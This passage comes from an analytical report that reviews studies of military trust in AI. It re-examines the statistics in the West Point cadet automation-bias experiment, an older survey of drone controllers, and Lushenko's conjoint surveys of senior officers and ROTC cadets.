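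These estimates are rough. By chance, the cadets could easily have received correct advice in 11 more or 11 fewer rounds than expected, which alone would move their estimate to about 35% or 68%. The civilians' estimate would fall to about 72% if their first answers were right 65% of the time in the test rounds. Still, the published figures are compatible with a sizeable difference in the direction that hypothesis 3 predicted, so they do not show that the two groups were equally averse. The researchers could settle this by recounting only the rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the first answer.

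The same problem affects their finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. Most of what was counted as aversion among cadets was probably agreement.

If the estimates are about right, the cadets accepted about half of the correct advice that contradicted them and about a tenth of the wrong advice. That is good calibration, and someone who can check the picture herself can achieve it without knowing anything about AI.

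### Two sets of switching rates

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also compared how often each group changed an answer for any reason, and they again report two sets of figures. The switching rates are 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians in their summary tables, but about half as high in their discussion of the results.

| Switching rate in the discussion | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from an algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
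| Advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Adviser "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The lower rates may count only switches in one direction, such as switches to wrong advice, as a share of all rounds with advice. That would fit the 3.9% and 9.0% in the easier rounds, provided that people followed wrong advice more often in the harder rounds, where they could not check it, but other explanations are possible. The rates in the summary tables are a better guide to how often people changed their answers because they match the researchers' definition of switching and the 23% that Horowitz and Kahn reported for the full 2022 sample. The lower rates can still be used to compare one kind of advice with another if the researchers calculated them all the same way.

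My reconstruction of the counts doesn't fully explain the 23% figure. It implies that civilians switched towards the algorithm's advice in only about 14% of the easier rounds. Harder rounds raise the average somewhat, and the rest of the gap may come from careless respondents who switched away from advice that agreed with them.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, a statistically significant difference. Civilians hardly reacted to the description. Whether the adviser was human or a machine made little difference to the cadets. The researchers see this as evidence that West Point teaches "justified confidence", meaning confidence that matches a system's real accuracy.

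The "extensively tested" description carried no information in this experiment, so the cadets who trusted the adviser more because of it did not benefit. If the lower rates count only switches towards wrong advice, the description made cadets nearly twice as likely to be misled. Outside the experiment, a system that has passed its tests usually is more reliable, so paying attention to a testing record is a good habit. But an armed force that trains its officers to rely on test results needs those results to be reported honestly and to cover the conditions in which officers will use the system.

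The comparison between human and machine advisers is a bigger problem for the researchers' explanation. Cadets switched 0.54 times as often as civilians after advice from an algorithm and 0.55 times as often after advice from a human. If cadets had learned about the particular failings of AI, the gap should be wider for the algorithm. The nearly identical ratios suggest that cadets were harder to sway in general. The researchers could check this by counting how often each group followed wrong advice from a human analyst in the easier rounds.

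### What the cadets thought of AI

After the task, both groups responded to the same seven statements about AI. The researchers report net agreement, the percentage who agree minus the percentage who disagree.

| Statement about AI | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| It has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| It is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| It is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
| It is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
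| It is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |

Defense One misreported several of these net scores as the share of people who agreed. A net score of +26.6 could mean that about 45% agreed, 18% disagreed and the rest had no view.

Cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than civilians, and also more worried about it. The researchers read this as a cautious and critical attitude, the opposite of what the literature on soldiers over-trusting AI would suggest. When they combined all seven statements into one score, however, cadets were only slightly more favourable to AI, at 0.61 compared with 0.59 for civilians.

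The researchers describe this small difference as highly significant, but their test counts each of a person's ten rounds as a separate observation. A person's attitude score is the same in every round, so this inflates the sample tenfold. Counting each person once cuts the test statistic from 5.5 to about 1.75, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The difference on the AI background index remains far above that threshold after the same correction.

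The statement about accuracy is the closest to stated trust, and the cadets were clearly more sceptical on it. But they answered after the task, when people who could identify the aircraft could have noticed how often the advice was wrong. The cadets may have arrived sceptical, or they may have learned from the task that this particular algorithm was poor. Asking half of the cadets for their opinions before the task would separate these explanations.

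### Whether cadets are further along the curve

The researchers also use the hump-shaped curve from 2022 to explain the result. They argue that cadets start "further along the curve towards accurate calibration" than civilians because cadets have a stronger background in AI.

To check this, the cadets' score has to be on the same scale as the curve. The cadets scored 0.32 for familiarity, 0.38 for experience and 0.53 for knowledge. The new index weights the three equally, which gives 0.41. The 2022 weights give 0.4 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.38 + 0.2 × 0.53 = 0.39. This may still be a little high, because the added question about science and engineering degrees probably raises the cadets' score.

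Horowitz and Kahn's fitted curve peaks at 0.42, so the average cadet, at 0.39, is very near the point where it predicts the most reliance on AI. The curve predicts that the average cadet will switch about 25% of the time, slightly more than the 24% or so it predicts for the average civilian, who is at 0.25.

The unadjusted averages from the 2022 survey fit the claim better. They peak near 0.22 and then decline, which puts the civilians close to the peak and the cadets beyond it. But the cadets' switching rate was 14%, and the fitted curve never falls below 16%, so the cadets' position on the curve cannot account for a rate that low.

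The researchers' model of wrong advice supports the same conclusion, since being a cadet still made a difference after controlling for the AI background index. If something about West Point protects cadets, this index does not capture it.

### Skill, dates and countries

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. Someone who can see that a wing tip matches the enemy's has little reason to accept contrary advice.

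The researchers reply that the gap remains after their model adjusts for practice scores. Adjusting for practice, age, sex, attitudes and AI background barely changes it. The raw counts imply that cadets had about 0.38 times the civilians' odds of following wrong advice, and the model gives 0.39. The 2022 survey also offers some support. Each extra practice round a respondent got right was associated with about 1.1 percentage points less switching after AI advice. Cadets got 1.25 more rounds right on average, which would explain only about 1.4 points of the nine-point gap in switching.

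However, five practice rounds are a poor measure of skill. Someone who can identify 77% of aircraft has about a one in three chance of getting three or fewer right out of five. The civilians' scores were only slightly more spread out than chance alone would produce, so most of the variation among them is luck. Adjusting for such a noisy measure removes only part of the effect of skill, and the rest appears as an effect of being at West Point. For the same reason, the true effect of skill in the 2022 survey could be several times larger than 1.1 points a round, enough to explain much of the gap.

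Differences in effort could have the same effect. The cadets took part at their course director's request and for course credit. The civilians came from online panels, and their near-chance scores in easy, untimed practice rounds suggest that many did not look closely. Inattentive respondents may click through some rounds and accept whatever appears in others, which would produce mistakes unrelated to trust in AI.

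The three years between the surveys are a second difficulty. The researchers collected the civilian data before the release of ChatGPT, which had more than 800 million weekly users by December 2025. They argue that the comparison is still fair. One of their reasons, that the aircraft task needs no technical knowledge, is sound. Another is that the average person has learned little about AI since then, but the civilians in this comparison were university-educated and under 26, and the researchers chose the age limit because age is closely related to the use of AI. They also say that some of the cadets' higher scores are "undoubtedly" due to greater exposure to AI since 2022. Their last reason, that training is what sets cadets apart, assumes what the comparison is meant to show. Young civilians in 2025 might be as wary as the cadets after three years of seeing chatbots make things up, or they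 might rely on AI more than ever, and finding out would require a new civilian sample.

Finally, all the cadets attended one American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries. Unlike the 2022 analysis, the West Point model does not adjust for country, so any difference between Americans and other nationalities becomes part of the apparent West Point effect. Comparing the cadets with only the American civilians would avoid this. If the 702 were spread evenly across the nine countries, about 78 would be American, with perhaps 87 easier rounds of wrong AI advice between them. That is too few for a precise estimate, but enough to show whether young Americans were unusually gullible or sceptical.

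### Whether training explains the gap

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the causal mechanism is beyond the scope of their paper, but they conclude that educational interventions and training can reduce some of the biases that come with AI decision aids. Horowitz went a little further when he told Defense One that the study "suggests that training to reduce the risk of automation bias" could be effective. Defense One went further still in its headline, which said that West Pointers can be trained to evaluate AI better.

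The study did not test the effect of training. All the cadets had been through West Point's programme, none of the civilians had, and nobody took the test both before and after a course. The cadets also differed from the civilians before any teaching, because they had applied to a selective military academy and won a place. They may already have been careful, competitive and good at visual puzzles when they arrived.

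In a 2024 brief on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues also used accidents involving cars, airliners and air-defence units to argue that organisations can reduce this bias through training, better design and better procedures. The West Point result fits that view, but it would look much the same if the academy simply admitted people who were already good at the task.

West Point could easily run the missing experiment by training a random half of a new class and testing everyone before and after. If the trained half followed wrong advice less often than the untrained half, and the difference was larger for advice from algorithms than for advice from human analysts, the researchers would have good evidence for their explanation.

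The researchers describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. That is doubtful, because Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, had already compared how novices and experts in a military context choose between help from a person and from an AI system. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the abstract of a larger experiment, in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting aid. It found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage, whereas many people had feared automation bias. If that holds more widely, the West Point researchers' uncertain finding on aversion matters more than their clearer finding on wrong advice.

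Some risk would remain even if officers' trust in AI were well calibrated. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, wrong advice will get through even if no individual is biased. In their experiment, each cadet decided alone, with no orders and no superior waiting for an answer.

It is also unclear how far the result applies beyond the academy. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he thinks it shows the way forward for US forces. A soldier who learned to use an aid in a short course at her unit has not had four years at West Point or an academic year devoted to humans and machines.

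## What senior US officers say would make them trust military AI

In 2014 and early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 450 American joint terminal attack controllers, who direct aircraft onto targets near friendly troops, and joint fires observers, who help them. They described combat situations and asked whether respondents would prefer a crewed aircraft or a drone. The controllers preferred crewed aircraft when troops on the ground were under fire. Macdonald and Schneider published the full study in *Security Studies* in 2019.

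The survey asked about drones flown remotely by human pilots, not about AI. It is a forerunner of the AI surveys because it asked the people who would rely on a new system when they would accept it, and found that their answers varied with the level of danger.

### Why ground controllers preferred a pilot overhead

Part of the reason was that drone pilots of the time saw the ground through a narrow, high-definition video feed, which soldiers compared to looking through a soda straw. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, accepted this finding but disputed the researchers' conclusion, arguing that the solution was better drones. Other reasons concerned the pilots themselves, whom Macdonald and Schneider reported hearing described as "coffee-drinking gamers" with no emotional tie to the troops below.

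In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) distinguished confidence, the belief that a drone can complete a mission, from trust, the willingness to use it for that mission. Their "confidence" is close to what this report calls stated trust. Their "trust" is closer to reliance, although they asked about preferences rather than observing choices. They could not find the point at which confidence becomes high enough to produce trust.

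Macdonald and Schneider tested whether experience with drones made controllers more willing to use them. Neither service in Iraq or Afghanistan nor having controlled an armed drone in combat made a significant difference. On average, drones accounted for 20% of the aircraft that respondents had controlled. Those above this average liked drones slightly more, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about three times in ten if experience had no influence (*p* = 0.308). Controllers who had more contact than average with drone pilots, in person or by phone, were about twice as likely to prefer drones or have no preference, but this difference was not significant either (*p* = 0.115). Macdonald and Schneider took the last two results as a sign that training and contact could help, which is plausible, but the survey does not establish it.

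Two groups of critics replied in War on the Rocks. Jon Askonas and Colby Howard pointed out that the researchers' first article did not state how many respondents had ever called in a drone strike. A team that included senior Predator and Reaper pilots wrote that the findings did not match what they had seen in hundreds of engagements. Macdonald and Schneider answered that they had set out to explain the controllers' perceptions, accurate or not.

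This is a fair answer, and surveys about AI have the same limit. They can show what officers believe would make a system trustworthy, but not whether the officers are right. The survey's age also matters, because drones and their cameras have changed since. The paper describes the survey as a "snapshot" of a snowball sample, in which early respondents help recruit later ones.

### The war-college experiment

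*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a preregistered conjoint experiment on senior officers' trust in military AI. Paul Lushenko, an army officer who teaches at the US Army War College in Pennsylvania, ran it there and at the Naval War College in Rhode Island in October 2023. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, and most respondents were between 36 and 55 years old. Each officer rated nine descriptions of a military system, which produced more than 800 ratings. Lushenko recruited officers he could reach rather than a random sample. A month later, he gave the survey to officer cadets.

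The survey asked each officer to imagine that the United States was fighting a large war against an equally strong opponent, and that its army had started to use "a new AI-enabled military technology". It then listed the circumstances in which the army used the technology and the outcomes. Software filled in nine features at random.

| Feature | Levels, with the baseline first |
|---|---|
| Platform | Aerial, ground, space |
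| Purpose | Strikes, intelligence collection, protection, communication relay |
| Precision | Moderate, substantial, maximum |
| Autonomy | Mixed-initiative (a person keeps some control), manual, full |
| Civilian casualties | 0–2, 20–22, 200–220 |
| Friendly soldiers saved | 0–2, 20–22, 200–220 |
| Contribution to the mission | Medium, low, high |
| Regulation | None, US, international |
| Another country that uses the system | Saudi Arabia, Israel, France, Turkey, China, Russia |

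The casualty features probably also had a higher band, because one officer wrote about systems that kill 1,000 to 2,000 civilians. Even without that band, the levels can form 52,488 descriptions, so the officers rated fewer than 2% of them. The method does not need a rating for every combination because it estimates the average effect of each feature.

After each description, the officer rated their trust in the system from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, so a rating of 2 became 0.25.

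He also checked whether respondents were paying attention. He included an attention question, looked at completion times, and showed every officer the same description before and after the nine main ones. The two ratings of that description agreed 87% of the time, and his results held up when he took these checks into account. His time limits were loose, however. An officer who finished in one minute, the shortest time he accepted, would have read eleven descriptions of nine features each at well under a second per feature.

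### Marginal means and AMCEs

The marginal mean of a level is the average rating of all the descriptions that contain it. Maximum precision had a marginal mean of 0.70, averaged over strike and intelligence systems, systems that killed nobody and systems that killed hundreds, and every other combination that came up.

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) measures a change. Write *Y*(*a*, *z*) for the rating an officer would give a description that has level *a* of one feature and a combination *z* of the other eight. The AMCE of moving from the baseline level *b* to level *a* is then

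AMCE(*a*, *b*) = average over officers and over all *z* of [*Y*(*a*, *z*) − *Y*(*b*, *z*)]

Nobody can see the same officer's first reaction to both versions. But because the software chose levels at random, a researcher can estimate the AMCE by subtracting marginal means:

AMCE(*a*, *b*) ≈ marginal mean of *a* − marginal mean of *b*

The marginal mean was 0.70 for maximum precision and 0.59 for moderate precision, so the AMCE of maximum precision is 0.11. Lushenko estimated all the effects together in a linear regression, which gives almost the same numbers, and accounted for correlation among each officer's nine ratings.

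Unlike the marginal mean, the average marginal component effect (AMCE) depends on the baseline. International regulation had a marginal mean of 0.67, against 0.66 for US regulation and about 0.58 for no regulation. Its AMCE is 0.09 with Lushenko's baseline of no regulation, but would be 0.01 with US regulation as the baseline.

Lushenko describes the AMCE as a change in the probability that an officer trusts the system. That would be right for yes-or-no answers, but the officers used a five-point scale. An AMCE of −0.31 therefore means that the average rating fell by 31% of the length of the scale, or about 1.2 points out of a possible 4, not that 31 officers in 100 stopped trusting the system.

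### What raised and lowered the ratings

| Change in the description | AMCE | Marginal means |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties, from 0–2 to the highest band | −0.31 | 0.78* to 0.47 |
| Precision, from moderate to maximum | +0.11 | 0.59 to 0.70 |
| Autonomy, from mixed-initiative to full | −0.09 | 0.68 to 0.59 |
| Regulation, from none to international | +0.09 | 0.58* to 0.67 |
| Purpose, from strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 | 0.61* to 0.68 |
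| Purpose, from strikes to protection | +0.05 | 0.61* to 0.66 |
| Contribution to the mission, from medium to high | +0.05 | 0.62* to 0.67 |

Each starred figure is the other marginal mean minus the AMCE. When Lushenko added controls for officers' characteristics and opinions, the effect of international regulation rose to 0.10 and the effect of a high contribution to the mission fell to 0.04. The effect of protection is statistically significant only at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%.

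Civilian casualties affect senior officers' trust more than any other factor. Maximum precision, international regulation, an intelligence role and a high contribution to the mission together raise trust by 0.32, barely enough to offset the 0.31 drop for the highest casualty band.

The size of an AMCE depends on how far apart the researcher sets the levels, so a casualty effect three times as large as the precision effect does not show that officers care three times as much about civilians as about precision. The casualty feature runs from almost nobody to at least 200 people, while the precision feature starts at "moderate". If Lushenko had included a system that was wrong half the time, the precision effect would probably have been much larger.

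The number of friendly soldiers saved mattered less. Systems that saved 0–2 soldiers had a marginal mean of 0.58, not far below the overall average. Several officers explained that they weighed soldiers saved against civilian deaths, and one was willing to accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many US soldiers. An AMCE would not reveal a rule like this, because it averages the effect of civilian deaths over every number of soldiers saved. Testing the rule would require estimating how the two features interact. Lushenko instead describes interactions between casualties and the contribution to the mission. He found that officers marked down systems that killed more than 20–22 civilians, however much those systems helped the mission.

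Lushenko infers from these results that officers expect to lose at least 20 or so soldiers in a war, and that remote weapons have therefore not eroded their sense of duty to civilians. The ratings clearly show concern for civilians, but they are weak evidence for the rest. Officers read how many soldiers were saved, not how many had died.

Officers trusted mixed-initiative systems most, rating them 0.68. They rated full autonomy 0.59 and manual operation around 0.64, if each level of autonomy appeared in a third of the descriptions. "I distrust autonomous systems that lack human oversight," one officer wrote. Another would "never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that it was a big part of the future. Officers still seem to have valued some help from the machine, since they trusted mixed-initiative systems more than manual operation, which leaves the most control with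 people.

As a group, the officers wanted regulation of some kind, but their ratings for international and US regulation did not differ significantly. This offers less support for Lushenko's prediction that trust would be strongest under international rules, although one officer did argue that only outside oversight could ensure compliance with international law.

Two of Lushenko's nine predictions failed. He expected officers to trust ground-based systems most, because he thought ground combat was the most vivid kind of war to a decision-maker, but the platform made no clear difference. One officer wrote that the "domain was unimportant". He also expected officers to trust a system more if an adversary used it, for fear of falling behind in an arms race, but the ratings were similar whichever country the description named.

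Officers may disagree even when the average result is null. Some respondents felt less confident when an adversary had the same technology, and one pointed out that China might then have developed countermeasures. If others felt more confident, as Lushenko had predicted, the two reactions could cancel out and leave an average effect (AMCE) near zero.

Lushenko also reports that congressional approval raises trust (0.14, again significant only at the 10% level), but this was not among the nine features he randomised. He appears to have asked officers for their own views after the ratings, and those who favoured congressional approval tended to trust the systems more. Because this comparison was not randomised, the link may reflect some other difference between the officers.

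Lushenko concludes that officers remain sceptical of AI, but their average rating does not seem very sceptical. Each of the three levels of precision appeared in about a third of the descriptions, so the average of their marginal means, 0.64, approximates the overall average. That is about 3.5 on the original scale, halfway between neutral and trust, and it includes many descriptions of systems that killed large numbers of civilians. Even full autonomy, at 0.59, stayed above the midpoint. Of the marginal means he discusses, only the one for the highest casualty band fell below it.

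### The trust score of one complete system

The AMCEs can also predict a rating for a whole description. The calculation starts from a baseline that combines the first level of every feature: an aerial system for strikes, with moderate precision and some human control, that kills 0–2 civilians, saves 0–2 soldiers, makes a medium contribution, faces no regulation and is also in use in Saudi Arabia.

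Its estimated score is the overall average of 0.64 plus, for each level, that level's marginal mean minus the average. Strikes have a marginal mean of 0.61, so they change the score by −0.03. The other changes are −0.05 for moderate precision, +0.04 for mixed-initiative control, +0.14 for few civilian casualties, −0.06 for few soldiers saved, −0.02 for medium contribution and −0.06 for no regulation. The platform and the other country make no clear difference, so they count as 0.

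0.64 − 0.03 − 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.14 − 0.06 − 0.02 − 0.06 = 0.60

This comes from rounded figures and could easily be off by 0.05. Now suppose that the system has maximum precision, makes a high contribution to the mission and operates under international regulation:

0.60 + 0.11 + 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.85

A score of 0.85 equals 4.4 on the original scale (1 + 4 × 0.85), between trust and strong trust. If civilian deaths from the same system were in the highest band, its score would fall to 0.54, or 3.2 on the original scale, close to neutral.

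The sum assumes that each feature has the same effect regardless of the others. That assumption fails for an officer who wants strict human control over strikes but does not mind an autonomous radio relay.

### Autonomous strikes

In his survey, Lushenko reports an effect of −0.12 for fully autonomous systems carrying out strikes, and effects of +0.10 to +0.11 for mixed-initiative systems doing intelligence, relay or protection work. In his 2024 account of the survey, he wrote that trust "reduces sharply" when machines act autonomously in lethal operations.

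How much more officers penalised full autonomy in strikes than on average depends on what the −0.12 figure compares. If it is the gap between a fully autonomous strike system and a mixed-initiative one, the penalty was only slightly larger than the average (−0.09), and the example system would score 0.73. If it is an extra penalty on top of the average one, the example system would score about 0.64. The second reading would be strong evidence that officers object to autonomous killing in particular. Under the first, a general dislike of full autonomy would explain the result almost as well.

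Officers' comments suggest that full autonomy reduces their trust more in strikes than in intelligence work. One officer wanted precision above 95% for strike systems with no human to hold accountable. The direct way to test for this difference is to compare the loss of trust in the two settings.

### Whether the ratings measure trust

Lushenko defines trust as a person's decision to use a technology because they believe it will reliably perform as expected. He separates this from judgements about whether its use is legitimate or rightful.

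The precision feature fits his definition well, since a more precise system makes fewer errors. The casualty feature does not, because officers read the number of civilian deaths as an established outcome. An officer who learns that a system killed more than 200 civilians may rate it low because the result appals them, even if they think the system did exactly what its makers intended. This makes the casualty effect, the largest in the study, the hardest to interpret as stated trust. Regulation is also ambiguous, because officers may take it as a sign that someone has checked the system, or they may just approve of regulation.

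Lushenko had reason to expect this problem. In a separate experiment at the same two war colleges that month, he asked officers to rate both their trust in a technology and their support for adopting it. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports that officers supported some uses of AI that they did not trust. In the conjoint experiment, officers could rate only their trust, so they had no separate way to express approval or disapproval.

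The ratings are also indirect evidence about trust in AI decision aids. Officers rated descriptions of systems and never received a recommendation. Most of the systems described were closer to a drone or a weapon than to advisory software. Only the mixed-initiative level resembles a decision aid, in which software recommends and a person decides. A fully autonomous system leaves nobody to accept or reject its advice, and a manually operated one may give none.

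Lushenko's survey gave officers no machine advice, so it cannot measure how often they defer to it. This weakens his argument that his findings contradict scholars who claim that service members defer uncritically to machines.

### From the battlefield to the war room

Lushenko has described the same experiment in two ways. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024), first published by West Point's Modern War Institute, describes a survey about "human-machine teaming" on the battlefield and opens with the debate over killer robots. By June 2025, the abstract of a conference talk, *AI, Trust, and the War-Room* (2025), described it as a study of AI in strategic decision-making. So does the 2026 article, which appeared in a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war. The date, the colleges, the nine features and several officers' comments match across the two descriptions.

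Tactical decisions concern particular fights, such as which vehicle to hit, while strategic decisions concern the war as a whole, such as whether to start it, how to deter an enemy and when to make peace. The officers read about a war that had already begun, in which the army was using a new technology on an aerial, ground or space platform for strikes and similar tasks. The scenario did not place AI in a war room or have it advise a president or a chief of staff, and the type of platform is hardly a meaningful feature of software that drafts a strategy.

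Lushenko acknowledges the gap and argues that the attitudes he measured probably carry over to other levels of war. He gives three reasons:

- Earlier research indicates that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. He takes this to mean that they think about a system's design and consequences wherever the military uses it.
- War-college officers have to connect tactical operations to campaign plans, and campaign plans to strategic goals. They may therefore apply the same considerations at every level.
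- Senior British officers in a 2025 study drew on largely similar considerations when they judged AI for tactical, operational and strategic decisions.

The second reason is the most persuasive, because these officers do work across levels. But it supports only a prediction of their answers, which is weaker than an observation. The first reason supports the opposite conclusion at least as strongly. If officers distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, their ratings of one may be a poor guide to their ratings of the other.

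In a separate experiment, Lushenko did vary the level of decision. Officers read about AI used for either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight, and a fifth group read a version that specified neither. Compared with that group, trust was 18.8% lower for strategic AI under machine oversight and 10.5% lower for strategic AI under human oversight. He concluded that officers' trust in AI depends on the level of decision and the kind of oversight.

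One could defend the 2026 argument by separating how much officers trust AI from what causes that trust. Officers might trust strategic AI less overall and still respond to precision, oversight and civilian harm in the same way. The carry-over argument depends only on those responses being the same, so lower average trust does not refute it.

The support ratings are harder to reconcile with that defence. Officers gave the most support to tactical AI under machine oversight, but their support for strategic AI under machine oversight was 18.3% below the comparison group. Machine oversight seems to have made officers more supportive of tactical AI and less supportive of strategic AI. If autonomy can raise support at one level and lower it at the other, a single AMCE for autonomy cannot describe both. These ratings measure support, not trust, but they are a reason to doubt that the conjoint results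 apply to strategic decisions.

Lushenko suggests that researchers who doubt his results carry over to strategic decisions add random descriptions to his survey that are explicitly about strategic questions, such as deterrence or how to end a war. The simplest way would be to make the level of decision a tenth feature. Half of the descriptions might have AI advise a brigade on targets, and the other half might have it advise the Joint Chiefs on whether to accept a ceasefire. The researcher would then estimate each feature's average effect on trust (its AMCE) separately for the two halves. If full autonomy lowered trust by about 0.09 in both, that would directly support the argument that the results carry over. With so few officers, though, only a large difference between the halves would be detectable.

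A strategic version would also need different features. "Precision" has a clear meaning for a strike but a much vaguer one for advice on a ceasefire, where nobody may ever learn whether the advice was right. Officers might care more about whether the software can explain its reasoning, what information it used, or whether human advisers agree with it. Lushenko tested none of these. The nine features he did test came mainly from research on public attitudes to drones and AI.

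## Cadets and senior officers compared

In November 2023, a month after his experiment at the war colleges, Lushenko extended the conjoint survey to students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains future officers at American universities. He reports that the cadets trusted AI-enabled systems more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

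Nearly 500 cadets completed the survey and gave more than 4,000 ratings, about five times as many as the senior officers. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the 95% confidence intervals around the cadets' averages should extend about 0.013 either side on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.03 for most of the senior officers' averages. The larger sample does not show whether the cadets who answered resemble those who did not.

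### What the two groups shared

Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, also published an article on cadets, *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024). In his later paper on the senior officers, Lushenko cites it as evidence that service members oppose handing decisions entirely to machines and want military AI to comply with domestic and international law. The senior officers' ratings suggest the same.

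| | Senior officers | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | About 0.64 | Higher |
| Full autonomy instead of some human control | Lowers trust by 0.09 | Also oppose handing decisions over entirely |
| International regulation instead of none | Raises trust by 0.09 | Also want compliance with the law |
| Moderate instead of maximum precision | Lowers trust by 0.11 | More willing to accept less accurate systems |

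In his summary of the cadet survey, Lushenko describes the results in words, without effect sizes or intervals. The middle rows therefore show only that the groups agree in direction, and one group could still care much more than the other. He also does not compare the groups on civilian casualties, the feature that most affected the senior officers' responses. That comparison matters because he describes lower accuracy as more false positives and misidentified targets, and it would be worrying if cadets accepted those errors and the resulting deaths.

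The survey software drew precision and casualties independently, so a cadet could read about a system with moderate precision that made a high contribution and killed almost no civilians. Rating that system highly is reasonable because, as described, its errors did little harm.

### Two ways to accept lower precision

Lushenko's two findings may be the same finding. If cadets rated every system slightly higher than senior officers did, they would also rate imprecise systems higher, even if they cared just as much about precision. In the table below, the senior officers' figures are real and both sets of cadet figures are invented.

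| Average rating | Senior officers | Cadets who rate everything higher | Cadets who care less about precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate precision | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Effect of precision | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Both groups of invented cadets trust imprecise systems more than the senior officers do, but only those in the last column care less about precision. An armed force might need to teach those cadets the consequences of false positives in the field, while the others, who just give higher ratings, might need only a general caution about AI.

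To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to compare the marginal means as well as the effects (AMCEs). Thomas Leeper, Sara Hobolt and James Tilley showed in 2020 that comparing only AMCEs can mislead, because the groups may rate the baseline differently. In this example, comparing only AMCEs would miss the difference between the first group of cadets and the senior officers, since both have an effect of 0.11.

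### How to test whether two effects differ

A common mistake is to conclude that two groups differ because an effect is statistically significant in one and not in the other. Lushenko reports a nonsignificant effect of 0.04 for protecting friendly soldiers among the senior officers. The same effect among the cadets would probably be highly significant, because they gave five times as many ratings.

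The correct test takes the difference between the two effects and divides it by the uncertainty of that difference:

*z* = (cadets' effect − senior officers' effect) ÷ √(SE² of cadets' effect + SE² of senior officers' effect)

SE is the standard error, the typical size of the random error in an estimate. A *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The senior officers' published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.015 for their average at maximum precision and 0.018 at moderate precision. The effect of precision, 0.11, is the difference between these averages, so its standard error is about 0.023. This is probably slightly too high, because the same officers rated both kinds of system, and a generous rater raises both averages. The cadets gave five times as many ratings, so the standard error of their effect would be about 0.010. The difference between the two groups'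 effects then has a standard error of √(0.023² + 0.010²), or 0.025.

If the cadets' effect was 0.08, the difference of 0.03 would give a *z* of 1.2. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 23% of the time if the groups did not really differ. If their effect was 0.05, as in the last column of the table, *z* would be 2.4 and the chance about 2%. The cadets' effect would have to be about 0.06 or lower to show that they cared less about precision than the senior officers did.

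A researcher can run the same test in one regression on all the ratings:

rating = *α* + *β* × precision + *γ* × cadet + *δ* × (precision × cadet) + the same terms for the other features + error

Here "precision" is 1 for maximum precision and 0 for moderate precision, and "cadet" is 1 for a cadet and 0 for a senior officer. The coefficient *β* is the effect of maximum precision on senior officers' trust, *β* + *δ* is the effect on cadets' trust, and *δ* is the difference to test. The coefficient *γ* is the gap in trust between cadets and senior officers for the baseline description alone, not the overall gap.

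Lushenko reports no such test in his summary. His claim that the cadets trusted the systems more is the easiest to support. Averaged over all the descriptions, a gap of about 0.035 would be statistically significant. That is only 0.14 points on the original five-point scale, so a statistically significant difference could still be trivial.

The claim about the mission is the hardest to test across the two groups because it involves precision, contribution to the mission and rank at once. The senior officers gave only about 90 ratings for each combination of precision level and contribution level. The gap between the groups would have to be roughly 0.12, about as large as the average effect of precision, to show that a high contribution raised cadets' tolerance of imprecision more than senior officers'. The cadet survey alone could detect an effect of about 0.05, so it could show that cadets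 accept less precision in exchange for a higher contribution, but not that they do so more readily than senior officers.

### Why the cadets might trust AI more

Lushenko writes that the cadets' trust does not come from misplaced optimism, the reason scholars usually assume. He seems to mean that cadets knowingly accept a flawed system because it helps them win. The ratings fit that account but do not rule out optimism. A cadet who expects AI to perform better than advertised might also pay little attention to the words "moderate precision". Asking cadets how many errors they expected from each system would help distinguish the two explanations.

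A cadet who accepts errors for the sake of the mission may also be expressing support for a system rather than trust in it, since she might expect it to fail fairly often and still want it.

In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discussed differences between generations. Lushenko said younger people are much more fluent with gaming and social media, and all three talked about "digital natives", who have used computers all their lives.

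Sparrow warned against deferring to digital natives. People who grow up with a technology may understand it better and so not share their elders' needless fears. Alternatively, the fears may have been right, and people may have stopped noticing the dangers because the technology is everywhere. In that case, cadets trust AI more because they have become less critical of it. The survey cannot show which explanation is correct. Henschke added that trust can be dangerous when it becomes an unquestioning attitude.

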